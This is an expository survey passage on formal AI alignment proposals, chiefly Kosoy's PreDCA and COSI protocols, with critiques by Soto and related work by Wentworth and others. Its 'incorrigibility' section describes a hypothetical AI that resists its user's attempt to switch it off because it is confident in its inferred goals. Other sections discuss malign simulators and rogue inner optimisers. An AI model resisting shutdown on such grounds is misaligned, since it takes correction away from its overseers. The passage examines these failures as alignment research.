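An AI that can list the agents in a world hypothesis and estimate what each wants still has to choose whose goals to serve. In Kosoy's protocol, the AI chooses by looking at its own origin. In the first version, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI finds the agents that could have kept it from existing, works out which are human, and pursues what those humans want. In a later review note on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment.

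Suppose Nadia switches on an AI in her office. A cat is lying beside the power cable, and an alien civilisation lives 1,000 light years away. A good hypothesis about this universe contains all of them, along with billions of other people and animals, and the AI has to identify Nadia as the one to assist.

### Agents that could have prevented the AI

Let G be the AI's program, and let H be another agent in the world hypothesis Θ. Then

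H is a precursor of G in Θ if there is some policy σ such that, had H followed σ, G's code would not have run.

An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have followed some policy that would have prevented the AI's code from running. The AI uses the bridge transform to check whether its code would run under a given policy. Suppose Nadia switched the AI on. She is a precursor because she could have left the switch alone. A cat that could have bitten through the power cable is also a precursor, even if it didn't know what the cable does, because the policy only has to exist. By the same definition, aliens that could have invaded Earth long ago are precursors too.

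Kosoy notes that this criterion could include any human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids. But it excludes everything that exists because of the AI. A robot that the AI later builds to take Nadia's place, for example, could not have prevented the AI from existing. The mathematics excludes the robot because the AI lists the running programs without first assuming anything about its own policy, and the list omits any program that depends on that policy. Kosoy needs this exclusion because otherwise the AI could create an agent with easily satisfied goals and make it the nominal user.

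### Hypotheses that already include the AI's creation

Kosoy herself pointed out a flaw in the definition. In infra-Bayesian theory, the usual way to apply a counterfactual is to keep only the possibilities in which the condition holds. Suppose a hypothesis allows only histories in which Nadia presses the switch at nine o'clock. If the AI asks what would have happened had she not pressed it, no possibilities remain, so the hypothesis becomes inconsistent and the AI fails to detect its most obvious precursor. The method works only if the hypothesis leaves H's choice open. An AI can safely assume this about its own future actions, but not about what other agents did in the past.

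Kosoy considers several reasons why this might not matter much. A hypothesis that fixes Nadia's choice might need so many extra bits that it has little weight. If a hypothesis instead leaves her choice completely open, whatever the AI is like, the worst case is that the AI never exists. An AI that plans for the worst case can't improve on that, so the hypothesis hardly affects its decisions. Or Nadia's choice might depend on the AI's policy, for instance because she switches the AI on only if she predicts that it will behave well. The policy then affects the worst case, and detection works.

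For the remaining cases, Kosoy proposes coarser hypotheses. A coarser version of Θ allows everything that Θ allows and more. One, for example, has the same laws of physics but leaves open whether Nadia pressed the switch. The AI takes all the coarser versions of Θ in its prior, weighted by simplicity, applies the counterfactual to the whole collection, and rescales the result. Kosoy calls this a "soft" counterfactual. Θ itself drops out because it contradicts the condition, but under the version that leaves Nadia's choice open, G does not run if the switch is untouched.

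The weighting may need more work. The hypothesis that anything can happen is coarser than every other hypothesis and takes very few bits to state. Under it, the AI might exist whether or not Nadia pressed the switch. If hypotheses like this one had most of the weight, the AI might not detect anyone. Kosoy lists "major conceptual holes" in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns, and thinks that gaining enough confidence in the definition will take mathematical research, not just informal analysis.

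### Separating people from animals, aliens and simulators

PreDCA next sorts the precursors into three classes. Humans are "benign". Animals, earlier AIs and other non-human agents that belong to ordinary history are "irrelevant". Agents who simulate the AI in order to influence it are "malign", and if the AI finds one in a hypothesis, it discards the hypothesis. The simulators could have declined to run the simulation, so they are precursors of the AI inside it, and the AI should find them when it looks for its makers.

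The cat is easy to classify because its agency score is far below Nadia's, but the aliens are harder. Under Kosoy's outline, the AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Taken literally, this rule would discard the true hypothesis if it contained aliens who could have reached Earth. The classifier therefore has to distinguish aliens who stayed at home from aliens who are running a simulation, even though both may be equally intelligent.

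Kosoy suggested that the classifier could use agency scores, the computing resources available to each agent, a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever the designers know about other AIs. She had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because it would need knowledge from outside computer science. Soto doubted that a model of human thinking would help much. Simulators may be very similar to humans, so the model would have to be very precise. It also could describe only how humans compute, not their bodies, because the theory represents agents as programs.

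Kosoy also expects the discarding step to prevent another kind of attack, in which the AI runs a calculation on an outside computer and the calculation takes control of the machine. If the AI would run the calculation only because of a malign hypothesis, discarding the hypothesis removes the reason to run it.

### Serving people as they were before the AI existed

In the last step, the AI infers the utility functions of the human precursors and combines them. It could rescale the functions from different hypotheses and average them, but Kosoy also suggests a vote in which each hypothesis gets votes in proportion to its weight. The vote selects a maximal lottery, which is a policy or a random mixture of policies that no alternative would beat on average in a head-to-head vote. This requires only each hypothesis's ranking of the policies, so the utility functions don't need a common scale.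 However, a hypothesis with 51% of the weight would always get its first choice, even if the people in it barely cared about the decision and the people in every other hypothesis faced disaster.

The AI takes its goal from the programs that people were running before it existed. It has no reward channel to seize, and it gains nothing by drugging Nadia until she wants something easier, because its goal refers to Nadia as she was. Kosoy points out that even taking her apart would leave the goal unchanged. The AI therefore has one less motive for harming her, and if it infers her earlier wishes correctly, they also count strongly against harming her.

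Kosoy expects full alignment to be easier than some tasks that sound more modest, because designers can specify the AI's goal by pointing to people. One such task is making an exact cellular copy of a strawberry and then doing nothing else. Nobody has that goal, so the AI would have no agent to find and imitate, and the designers would have to define the task themselves.

### Finding the user through a tight causal loop

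If the AI served all its human precursors, it would have to take account of people who died thousands of years ago. Kosoy therefore added a method for identifying one particular user. In the office, Nadia reads everything the AI prints, and the AI watches much of what she does through a camera. Each responds to the other within seconds, and no other agent is as closely connected to the AI during its early history.

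The method measures this connection by mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For actions a and observations o,

I = the sum, over all a and o, of P(a, o) × log₂[P(a, o) ÷ (P(a) × P(o))]

The AI considers a counterfactual in which one agent acts at random and calculates how much the other agent's observations reveal about those actions. Because the actions are random, any mutual information between them and the observations must come from the actions' effects.

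Suppose the AI shows a red or a green light at random. Nadia always sees the colour, so she receives one bit. The cat hears a click that matches the colour 75% of the time, which gives it about 0.19 bits. In the other direction, Nadia types "yes" or "no" at random, and the AI always reads it correctly. The cat walks left or right at the edge of the camera's view, and the AI can tell which with 60% accuracy. The table shows the results for the first hour, with invented times for Nadia and the cat.

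| Agent | Bits per action, AI to agent | Bits per action, agent to AI | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | 1 | 2 seconds |
| Cat | 0.19 | 0.03 | 5 seconds |
| Aliens | 0 | 0 | 2,000 years |

Roughly, the user is the precursor that the AI could affect, and be affected by in return, in the shortest time. More exactly, Kosoy considers everything the AI could have affected since it started and everything that could have affected what it has observed by a time t. The user is the precursor that belongs to both groups at the smallest t.

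A real camera cannot record every nerve signal in Nadia's brain, so the connection from her to the AI is weaker than the one from the AI to her. Kosoy's more precise version also selects Nadia. It fixes t at a time when the designers expect only the user to have completed the loop, and then chooses the agent with the most mutual information.

This requires a definition of cause and effect between programs, which Kosoy gets by applying the bridge transform twice. The first application determines which programs the universe runs. The AI then treats this result as if it were the physical world and applies the transform again to find which programs affect whether others run. This also covers observations, because running a program on different inputs counts as different computations. Kosoy found two natural ways to set up the second application and was not sure which was correct.

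### From PreDCA to superimitation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents the 2023 version of the protocol as Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy later renamed Computational Superimitation (COSI). To "superimitate" someone is to take their policy and pursue the same goals significantly better than they do. Most research on inferring goals from behaviour aims only to match a person's performance, or to improve on it by removing random mistakes.

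The AI needs some advantage to do better than the user. Giving it more sensors and more ways to act could provide one, but this can go wrong if the user's goals refer to observations. An AI could give itself the apparent experience of Nadia enjoying herself without making Nadia any happier. If the AI instead acts alongside Nadia and tries to improve what she observes, it could succeed by feeding her pleasant illusions. These failures are part of the reason for defining goals in terms of which programs the universe runs, and for relying on better computing hardware for the AI's advantage.

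The full procedure is simpler than PreDCA's. In each hypothesis, the AI

1. finds all the agents;
2. looks for the user by means of the causal loop;
3. discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one;
4. infers the user's utility function from the user's program, as it was before the AI began to influence it.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Kosoy explained to Soto that any agent whose loop is tighter than a set threshold counts as a user. The AI no longer has to classify the aliens, because their 2,000-year round trip is far longer than any sensible threshold.

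If the thresholds are too generous, the cat counts as a second user, and the AI discards the true hypothesis because it contains two users. This failure is unsafe. If the true hypothesis had 98% of the weight and a false hypothesis with a single user had the other 2%, the AI would act entirely on the false one. Kosoy warns that designers must set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure that the room contains no other agents. He compares the risk to *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's body merges with that of an insect that got into his teleporter.

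Kosoy adds an optional stage of bargaining because the basic rule ignores gains from trade between hypotheses. Suppose the AI finds Nadia in one hypothesis and a man named Omar in another. Both think the hypotheses are equally likely, and both care about what happens in either universe. Under the basic rule, the AI serves only Nadia if the first hypothesis is true and only Omar if the second is. Each values the result at 1 when the AI serves them and 0 when it serves the other, so each has an expected value of 0.5. A compromise that both value at 0.8 in either universe would be better for both. But an AI following the basic rule would reject it, because within each hypothesis the AI considers only one person's values, and that person values being served alone at 1.

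In the extra stage, the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs and uses Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fallback, here the policy from the basic rule. The compromise gives Nadia and Omar gains of 0.3 each, so it scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A lopsided plan with expected values of 0.95 for Nadia and 0.6 for Omar scores 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, so the AI picks the compromise.

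COSI gives less weight than PreDCA to people other than the user. It assumes a single user, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader, which is a large omission for a system powerful enough to reshape the world. Kosoy speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among all the agents who could have affected its creation, which would make a separate rule for groups unnecessary. If the AI did not, other people's interests would count only as much as Nadia cared about them.

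### What an alignment guarantee would have to show

Kosoy hopes to prove that an AI built to this design would be aligned, under stated assumptions. The proof would need a definition of "aligned", and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes one called Criterion A. An AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximises

E[U], the expected value of the user's utility function U, calculated with the user's own beliefs

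It can make sense to judge a superhuman AI by the beliefs of someone who knows less. Suppose Nadia thinks an old bridge has an 80% chance of being safe. Crossing it safely would save time worth 10, but she would lose 100 in a collapse, so by her beliefs crossing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. An AI that can inspect the bridge without any loss and crosses only if it is safe is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Nadia should therefore want this AI by her own beliefs, although it will end up knowing more than she does. By the same beliefs, an AI that starts out certain the bridge is safe and crosses without looking is worth −12. Criterion A therefore allows the AI to learn more than the user, but the AI should start from similar beliefs.

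The criterion requires both "axiological alignment", meaning that the AI has the user's utility function, and "epistemic alignment", meaning that its beliefs are compatible with the user's. Kosoy argues that epistemic alignment is enough for inner alignment, the absence of learned components that pursue goals of their own. In her design, the AI learns hypotheses and then calculates a policy from them. She suspects that calculating the policy cannot produce a new agent, because it involves no learning, so any rogue agent would have to be part of a hypothesis. An AI whose starting beliefs differ too much from the user's might accept a hypothesis that the user would have rejected.

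Christiano's simulators are one example of how this could happen. Another is an AI that assumes running a calculation never has side effects. It might simulate a dangerous agent that then escapes from the simulation. Kosoy claims that COSI is the only protocol she knows of with an account of robust inner alignment, and that it does not limit the AI's capabilities much. The account depends on a clear separation between learning and planning, which many current systems lack. She would treat learned estimates of how good an action is as part of the hypothesis.

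For axiological alignment, designers also have to decide what kind of agent a person is. If people are physicalists like the AI, their goals already refer to which programs the universe runs. If they instead treat their own viewpoint as special, as AIXI does, designers could build an AI that also treats the user's viewpoint as special, or translate the user's goals into physicalist terms. In 2023, Kosoy had only an early sketch of such an AI, and the monotonicity principle was still an obstacle to the translation. Ogren's repair seems to remove that obstacle, but it does not settle which description fits people best.

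### Why an AI and its user might agree

The argument for epistemic alignment depends on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, according to which two physicalist agents in the same universe will end up with similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. The conjecture resembles Robert Aumann's theorem that two Bayesian reasoners with the same prior cannot disagree about a probability if their estimates are common knowledge.

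Agents like AIXI can disagree even when they have seen the same events, because each one's prior favours simple descriptions of its own observations. In the earlier comparison, the true hypothesis took 800 bits and the malign one took 720, including 200 to pick out the target. Suppose the target is Nadia's AI, which makes important decisions, while Nadia herself matters so little to simulators that picking her out would take 300 bits. For her, the malign hypothesis takes 820 bits. The AI therefore gives the malign hypothesis 2^80 times the weight of the true one, while Nadia gives the true one 2^20 times the weight of the malign one.

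A physicalist hypothesis describes a universe without reference to one agent's observations. To fool the AI, which watches Nadia closely, the simulators have to include a detailed Nadia in their simulation, so her program also runs in their universe. If Nadia is also a physicalist, she has to consider that she may be in the simulation, even though the simulators built it for the AI. She and the AI should then give the simulation hypothesis similar weight.

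If the conjecture is true, simulators can influence the AI only through a hypothesis that Nadia should also believe. That hypothesis still contains Nadia, in a tight loop with the AI, so the AI finds her and serves her goals. Kosoy thinks this might protect the protocol from malign hypotheses even without a classifier.

However, Nadia and the AI could agree and both be wrong. If a careful reasoner in Nadia's position should believe that she is in a simulation, the AI will believe it too, and it may do what the simulators want because this seems best for Nadia. Criterion A allows this. The conjecture therefore protects Nadia from an AI that reasons worse than she does, but it does not address the more general worry that good reasoning leads to simulation hypotheses.

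The conjecture is informal, and it may also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. This would make the argument circular, since the AI would need to have Nadia's goals before it could be sure to infer them correctly. Kosoy hopes the circularity can be resolved as it is in certain games between computer programs, where each program cooperates because it can prove that the other will. In those games, a result called Löb's theorem prevents an infinite regress.

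Nadia's prior must also be close enough to the AI's. Kosoy compares the difference to a change of universal computer and hopes it is small. More data would remove its effects if the AI could recover from every mistake, but some mistakes are irreversible. The argument also depends on Nadia reasoning as a physicalist, and it is unclear whether people do.

### Whether simulators could take the user's place

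Soto, who had criticised the bridge transform, also questioned Kosoy about user identification. If the simulators responded to the AI faster than Nadia does, a rule that picked the tightest loop would pick them instead of Nadia. Kosoy answered that under the threshold rule both Nadia and the simulators would count as users, so the AI would discard the hypothesis.

Soto then asked whether simulators could push Nadia outside the threshold and leave themselves as the only user. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to match everything the AI can see, including Nadia's responses to it, or the AI will reject the hypothesis. Soto suggested that the simulators could still add tiny delays in places the AI cannot observe in detail, such as parts of Nadia's brain, but accepted that a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference if her loop takes 2 seconds and the threshold is 10.

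Kosoy considered a crude simulation of Nadia more worrying, because it might fool the AI without registering as an agent. If the simulators then had a tight loop of their own, the AI would find exactly one user, the wrong one. Kosoy offered two possible answers. The agent detector could accept crude versions of people as candidates, or any simulation crude enough to cause this problem but convincing enough to fool the AI might turn out to be an agent with goals similar to Nadia's. She thought settling the question probably required more of the mathematics.

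These replies cover simulators who try to become the user. Simulators could instead leave Nadia as the only user. The AI would then have the right goals, but the simulators could still mislead it about the consequences of its actions. The rule for discarding hypotheses does not rule this out, so the defence depends on the agreement conjecture.

### Whether the search is still dangerous

Soto's main worry was that PreDCA does not remove the central danger. The AI must search an enormous space of hypotheses for the true one, and the hypotheses determine its actions. This search might therefore be as hard to make safe as searching directly for the AI's code, which was the original problem. If PreDCA relies on a collection of approximate filters to remove bad hypotheses, it has the same weakness as many other proposals.

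Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such filters were necessary, apart from the rule about the number of users. She wants a theorem, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that the whole system is immune to attack. Soto objected that there are too many possible attacks for any procedure to exclude. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where protocols can resist every attack within a stated model, however many there are. Soto agreed that the variety of attacks does not show that a defence is impossible. The comparison supports only that point, because cryptographers have exact definitions of security and have proved many results from them, while Kosoy has an informal conjecture.

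Soto also argued that a rogue optimiser could form in the procedure that updates the hypotheses. A brute-force search is too simple to contain one, but a real AI would need shortcuts, and some of these might favour hypotheses that get Nadia slightly wrong in ways useful to the optimiser. Kosoy rejected the premise because the AI in her plan uses an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, as some simpler learning algorithms do. Soto said that this resolved the misunderstanding behind the objection. The guarantee, however, depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet found.

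### Locking in the user's values

COSI takes the user's goals from before the AI existed. This protects the goals from manipulation but also fixes them at that moment, a "lock-in" that worried Soto. Nadia probably wants future people to make many decisions for themselves, and the AI would respect that. But it would infer her values from messy human behaviour, and even with a very good theory it might fail to separate what people broadly agree on from the quirks of one civilisation. Soto thought some of those quirks could have awful consequences, and that they would permanently affect the future.

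Kosoy replied that she did not consider lock-in a meaningful concern. Soto understood her to mean that she cares about satisfying her current preferences, which may include humanity's long-term flourishing, and not about some "potential" independent of them. Soto added that most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through evidence and careful reasoning, would probably disagree. Kosoy agreed that they would and said that most of them are confused about ethics.

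Kosoy's reply is consistent if the AI has inferred Nadia's preferences correctly. If she wants to keep learning and to act on her later judgement, that wish is part of her utility function, so fixing the function does not prevent her from changing her mind. But Soto's worry was partly that the inference would go wrong, and the reply does not address that. An AI that mistakes one of Nadia's prejudices for a basic value will keep serving the prejudice after she has given it up.

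### An AI that stops deferring

Kosoy lists "incorrigibility" among the protocol's weaknesses. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its makers, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it has understood Nadia, and she tries to switch it off. Switching it off would lose her something worth 100 if the AI is right, and prevent a loss of 1,000 if it is wrong. The expected loss from obeying is 99.9 and the expected benefit is 1, so the AI resists. It should treat her attempt as evidence that it is wrong, but its estimate may not change much if it can explain the attempt as a mistake on her part.

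This is especially serious because nobody outside the AI can easily check the utility function it infers. Kosoy replies that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, is too poorly specified to formalise well, and that good enough tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. She also suggests adding a "Hippocratic" principle to keep the AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance. She thinks a weak form of corrigibility like this might be feasible.

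COSI remains part of Kosoy's programme. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her unsuccessful funding request to hire a third researcher for her group CORAL, describes Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate for a protocol that researchers could formally prove effective. In a later online exchange, a critic worried that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligent AI. Kosoy answered that she hopes to build one based on COSI or a successor, but only after the theory is much more developed and researchers have tested its assumptions extensively, on paper and in scaled-down models. Even then, she said, she would go ahead only if she could not feasibly wait longer because other projects were about to create an unaligned superintelligence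 and refused to pause.

Kosoy said that CORAL would support a global moratorium that also applied to CORAL. Without one, CORAL would not promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come. A small group could therefore have to decide under time pressure whether to rely on the guarantee, and the AI might not let them reverse that decision.

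## From a mathematical definition to a system that can be built

Christiano's definition, QACI and COSI all range over every possible program. No computer can search them all, so a real AI has to estimate the defined quantity well enough to act on it. Its builders have the separate problem of making it pursue that estimate. Engineers usually train the parts of an AI instead of writing them, so they do not fully know what those parts compute.

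The cleaning robot shows why g is hard to estimate. The AI has to know how often a random policy does as well as the robot. With ten junctions, one random policy in 1,024 did as well, so a computer could estimate that frequency by trying several thousand policies. With 100 junctions, it would have to try about 10^30 policies to find a single match. If it could measure progress along the route, it could estimate the chance of getting each group of ten junctions right and multiply the results, which would take far fewer trials. But a goal such as "live well" has no obvious checkpoints for measuring progress.

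Making the AI pursue the estimate causes further problems. A search for the best plan tends to pick one whose value the AI has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the AI's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the AI will overrate the plan that looks best by about 0.32. And if the builders train a network to score well on the estimate, the network may learn some other goal that produced the same behaviour in training.

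### A learned world model with a separate search

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) adapts PreDCA to an AI that learns its world model. Participants in a training programme for alignment researchers wrote the paper under Wentworth's supervision. They assume that the first AI with general human-level abilities will arrive fairly soon and will resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search for good moves. This AI would have a much larger model and a stronger search than EfficientZero.

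Their most important assumption is that designers write the search themselves and can give it any utility function. The system then pursues whatever function it receives, and most of the work lies in finding the right one:

1. Train a network to predict observations, and judge it only on accuracy. At each moment the network holds a latent state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the world.
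2. Look in this model for the operator, the one person whose goals the AI should serve. A recognition program and an agent detector, the "Agentometer", give a probability to each policy that the operator might be following.
3. Infer the operator's goals. A program called the "Utiliscope" converts the probabilities of policies into probabilities of utility functions, which score sequences of latent states.
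4. When the inferred utility function is good enough, connect the search. It uses the world model to predict the results of different series of actions, and chooses the series that scores highest.

The world model keeps learning after the last step, so the estimate of the operator's goals should improve too. The method can also use everything the model has learned about people, including psychology and neuroscience, to work out what the operator would do in situations that never arose.

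The Utiliscope starts from PreDCA's formula, which trades one bit of g against one bit of complexity. The proposal predicts that this rate is wrong and suggests testing the method on simple agents to find a better one. The rate can change which goal the AI infers. Suppose that the goal "be healthy" takes 20 bits and gives the operator a g of 30, while "be healthy, but skip exercise when tired" takes 35 bits and gives a g of 40. At one to one, the scores (g minus complexity) are 10 and 5, so the first goal is 32 times as likely. If g counts double, the scores are 40 and 45, and the second goal is 32 times as likely. The AI would then treat skipping exercise as something the operator values instead of a lapse. A rate that works for simple test agents may not work for people, who make more systematic mistakes.

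### What the proposal drops from PreDCA

| Task | PreDCA | *Finding Goals in the World Model* |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the world | Many world hypotheses, which use sets of probability distributions | One trained network |
| Find the programs in it | The bridge transform | No known method |
| Choose whom to serve | Find agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, then classify them | Recognise the operator |
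| State the goal | In terms of which programs the universe runs | In terms of latent states |

The largest gap is the lack of a method for finding programs. According to the proposal, it is unclear, "even in principle", how to identify all the programs running in a neural network's world model. Calculating g also requires replacing the operator's policy with random ones and predicting the results. In a network, the numbers that predict Nadia's behaviour may also help to predict her colleagues' behaviour, so changing them would change the predictions for the whole office. The network may also lack a complete policy for Nadia and contain only shortcuts that predict her well in familiar situations. One participant later called this the key difficulty and said it made the motivation for Kosoy's physicalist theory much clearer.

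Without PreDCA's causal test, the recognition program has to do more to distinguish people from other agents. The Agentometer might find chess programs, thermometers or evolution, which have simpler goals than people and may score higher on its measure of intelligence. It might also find malign agents. According to the proposal itself, recognition would be easier if the program looked for the agents responsible for the AI's existence.

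Stating goals in terms of latent states also brings back Soares's diamond problem. As the network learns, the numbers in its latent state can change meaning, so an old utility function may start to score the wrong things. The AI would have to infer the function again after each update. The participants also worry that the network's concepts may be very unlike ours, in which case a preference for simple utility functions could favour strange goals. They do not know how long a sequence of latent states the function should score. A sequence as long as the history of the universe seems impractical, but a very short one could not represent much of what people care about.

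### Failures the participants expected

Some of the expected failures come from the measure itself. If the AI compares policies in the operator's current situation, and the operator is about to die whatever they do, every policy does equally well and g is zero. If it instead compares them across all environments, weighted by simplicity, the result depends mostly on how the operator would do in extremely simple worlds. People may also be bad at achieving the goals they would endorse, in which case the method would return a simple goal they would reject. The participants thought this unlikely but said it might be an empirical question.

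They were more worried about learned components that pursue goals of their own. Such a component could form among the shortcuts that speed up the search or the Agentometer. The Agentometer also simulates many agents, some of which might try to gain influence. The world model might begin to predict strategically instead of accurately, and keeping it small would not be enough to prevent this, because it has to model agents anyway. The participants suggested using the Agentometer to look for hidden agents in the world model's description of the AI itself, but did not work out how. One participant first considered rogue components a side issue but came to see them as the main problem with the approach.

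A less transparent design might also reach human-level ability first, because components that are trained together can adapt to one another. The participants replied that separate components might need less data. But one of them later concluded that systems like EfficientZero were unlikely to reach that level, and that the core of intelligence would be a powerful search that a network learns during training. If that is right, the proposal loses its main advantage, because designers cannot simply give a utility function to a search they did not write.

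The participants programmed a small example with short lists of possible utility functions, policies and environments, and an agent that was separate from its environment. This shows that a computer can do the calculation when given the lists, but not that it can find a person inside a trained network. In a more demanding experiment, researchers would train a world model on recordings of agents whose goals they had chosen, and check how often the method found the right agent and goal. They should then run a search on the inferred goal and score the results by the true one, since two goals that predict the same behaviour can produce very different results under a strong search.

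A reader of the proposal asked why it needs so much mathematics. If researchers can detect bundles of preferences in a world model, they could use whichever bundle becomes active when the AI talks to the operator or sees them on camera. This would help narrow the search. But the AI's models of what the operator wants and of what the operator will say are likely to be active at the same times, and a powerful AI should pursue only the first.

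### Using a concept the network already has

Wentworth's own plan, as updated in *The Plan* (2025), relies more heavily on interpreting a trained network. Researchers would first learn enough about agency and abstraction to interpret a network's internal concepts reliably. They would then look for a good target among those concepts and direct the system's search at it. They would not have to define "agent" or "utility function" over all programs in advance, and they could use a search that the network had learned if they could find it.

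The plan works only if the network has concepts that people can recognise and use. Wentworth expects many concepts to be "natural abstractions", which very different minds would reach because of how the world is. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their motion. Soon the only information that helps predict the gas is its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. A person, an AI and an alien would all have to use these quantities to predict it.

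Natural latents, Wentworth's main mathematical tool, generalize this. Roughly, a natural latent is information that an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for everything those parts reveal about one another. For example, if someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times, the coin's probability of landing on heads is a natural latent of the flips. Either half of the flips gives a good estimate of this probability, and anyone who already knows it learns nothing about the second half from the first.

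The theory helps identify what information a useful summary contains, but it is much less help in working out how to represent that information or what laws connect one summary to another. Researchers know even less about how a network stores such summaries. Wentworth thinks the foundation will probably be singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, or something like it. A commenter objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network, whereas actual training moves step by step through nearby settings. What a network learns could then depend on the path training takes, which would make it less certain that different networks share the same concepts. Wentworth worked mostly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 described the search for the next step as "wide open, very exploratory".

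Another commenter doubted that the network would contain the right target at all. Concepts such as love and humour may be much less natural for an AI than for humans. How people's values change as they learn and reflect also seems to depend on how human minds work. The AI would therefore need an indirect target, such as what people would want after reflection, and the commenter did not see why it would form this concept unprompted or how anyone would direct a search at it. A language model clearly has some concept of love, since it can discuss love sensibly, but the plan needs a concept that stays accurate when a powerful search looks for extreme cases. If the commenter is right, designers may still need a formal definition of what a person wants. The approaches could help each other, since *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests that natural abstractions could supply its missing list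 of the objects and programs in a network.

### Learning guarantees and their distance from COSI

Kosoy's group instead tries to prove what an agent can learn before anyone builds it. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider an agent that makes T decisions in a row. After each action, it observes an outcome and calculates a reward between 0 and 1. A model gives a set of probability distributions for each action, and the environment can choose any distribution in the set, even in response to what the agent did earlier. A household robot could therefore have exact expectations about furniture and only loose ones about people.

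The agent does not know which model is true. If V is the best expected reward per decision that the true model guarantees, then

regret = T × V − the agent's expected total reward

in the worst environment that the model allows. The paper's Theorem 1 states that an agent using their algorithm has

regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β ÷ T)

Here β limits the total inaccuracy of the agent's predictions, α limits how much it overestimates its rewards in total, and δ is the chance that either limit is exceeded. D(ε) is the reward per decision that the agent may lose because its experience barely distinguishes some models from its current beliefs. In favourable cases, regret grows roughly with the square root of T. If V is 0.6 and regret is at most 3√T, the agent averages at least 0.57 over 10,000 decisions and at least 0.597 over a million.

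To make predictions, the agent runs an imaginary betting market with one bettor for each model. If the market's predictions stayed wrong, a bettor with a true model would keep winning. No bettor can win more money than the market contains, so the total error is limited. For n models, β is at most ln(2n ÷ δ). With a million models and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 19, however many decisions the agent makes. With 2^1,000 models, the limit is only about 698, but the market needs 2^1,000 bettors, and Appel and Kosoy do not claim that their algorithm is computationally efficient. The theorem shows that limited data can be enough to choose among a vast number of hypotheses, but it does not show how a real computer could do it.

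The theorem also covers much less than COSI requires. It takes the reward function as given, whereas COSI has to infer a user's goals. The theorem doesn't address how to find programs or users in a world hypothesis. In the theorem, the true model guarantees V at every decision, whatever happened before, so no mistake can permanently ruin the agent's prospects. A powerful AI, however, could easily make such a mistake. Kosoy lists "traps", meaning dangerous irreversible events, among the problems her group is working on.

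*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without actions or rewards. The learner predicts a set of possible outcomes, and a hidden rule determines which outcomes are actually possible. A prediction is correct if it includes the outcome that occurs and nothing that the rule forbids. For example, a learner watching a parked car should allow for the car staying put or pulling away, but not for it reaching full speed in an instant. Learning which outcomes to exclude is difficult because an outcome that did not happen may still have been possible.

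Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N predictions either stays below a fixed limit, grows like √N, or grows like N, depending on the problem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √N means about 1,000 mistakes in a million predictions. The result helps explain when an agent can learn hypotheses that leave some things open, as Kosoy's physicalist hypotheses do, but it does not address whose goals the agent should serve.

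The paper on regret appears in PMLR's *Proceedings of Thirty Eighth Conference on Learning Theory*, and the paper on prediction is listed in the same conference's 2026 *Conference Program*. This is good evidence that learning theorists outside alignment take the mathematics seriously, but it doesn't show whether COSI would work.

### A small group and a disagreement about time

Very few people are doing this work. Kosoy's undated funding request lists the team as herself and Appel and reports spending of about $400,000 over the previous year. ALTER (2025), an Israeli non-profit that helps administer the group, reported in mid-2025 that the group had become a separate organisation and that one researcher had left. In a 2026 update, ALTER wrote that the group had support from the British government bodies AISI and ARIA and the funder Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027.

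Whether this pace is sensible depends on how much time remains and whether safer versions of current systems would be good enough. Kosoy and the researcher Abram Demski gave different answers in a 2025 discussion on *abramdemski's Shortform*, a page of Demski's brief posts. Demski wanted researchers to develop safer technology that leading AI companies could adopt. If the companies had an alternative, they would find it easier to take warning signs about their existing systems seriously. The possible routes Demski listed ranged from small changes to current generative AI, through scaling up infra-Bayesianism, to inventing a new theory.

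Wyeth replied that a competitive version of infra-Bayesianism would probably end up as a change to how companies train language-model agents, making them generalise more cautiously. Wyeth also doubted that theorems about environments without traps would help make such agents safe. Kosoy and Demski both replied to Wyeth but not to each other.

Kosoy wrote that she did not usually consider "building a safer LLM agent" a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess at a viable route was COSI, but she thought researchers needed a theory of agents before they could be confident about any approach. She compared such a theory to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems. She declined to discuss rough practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought the information could be dangerous.

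Demski thought Wyeth lacked imagination about what could compete with current models. Demski suggested that some neural architectures close to current ones might become capable agents without training on rewards for whole chains of reasoning. They would be more like systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it, and they might be easier to inspect. Demski called this "super speculative". Such a design would at least suit *Finding Goals in the World Model*, which needs a world model separate from the search.

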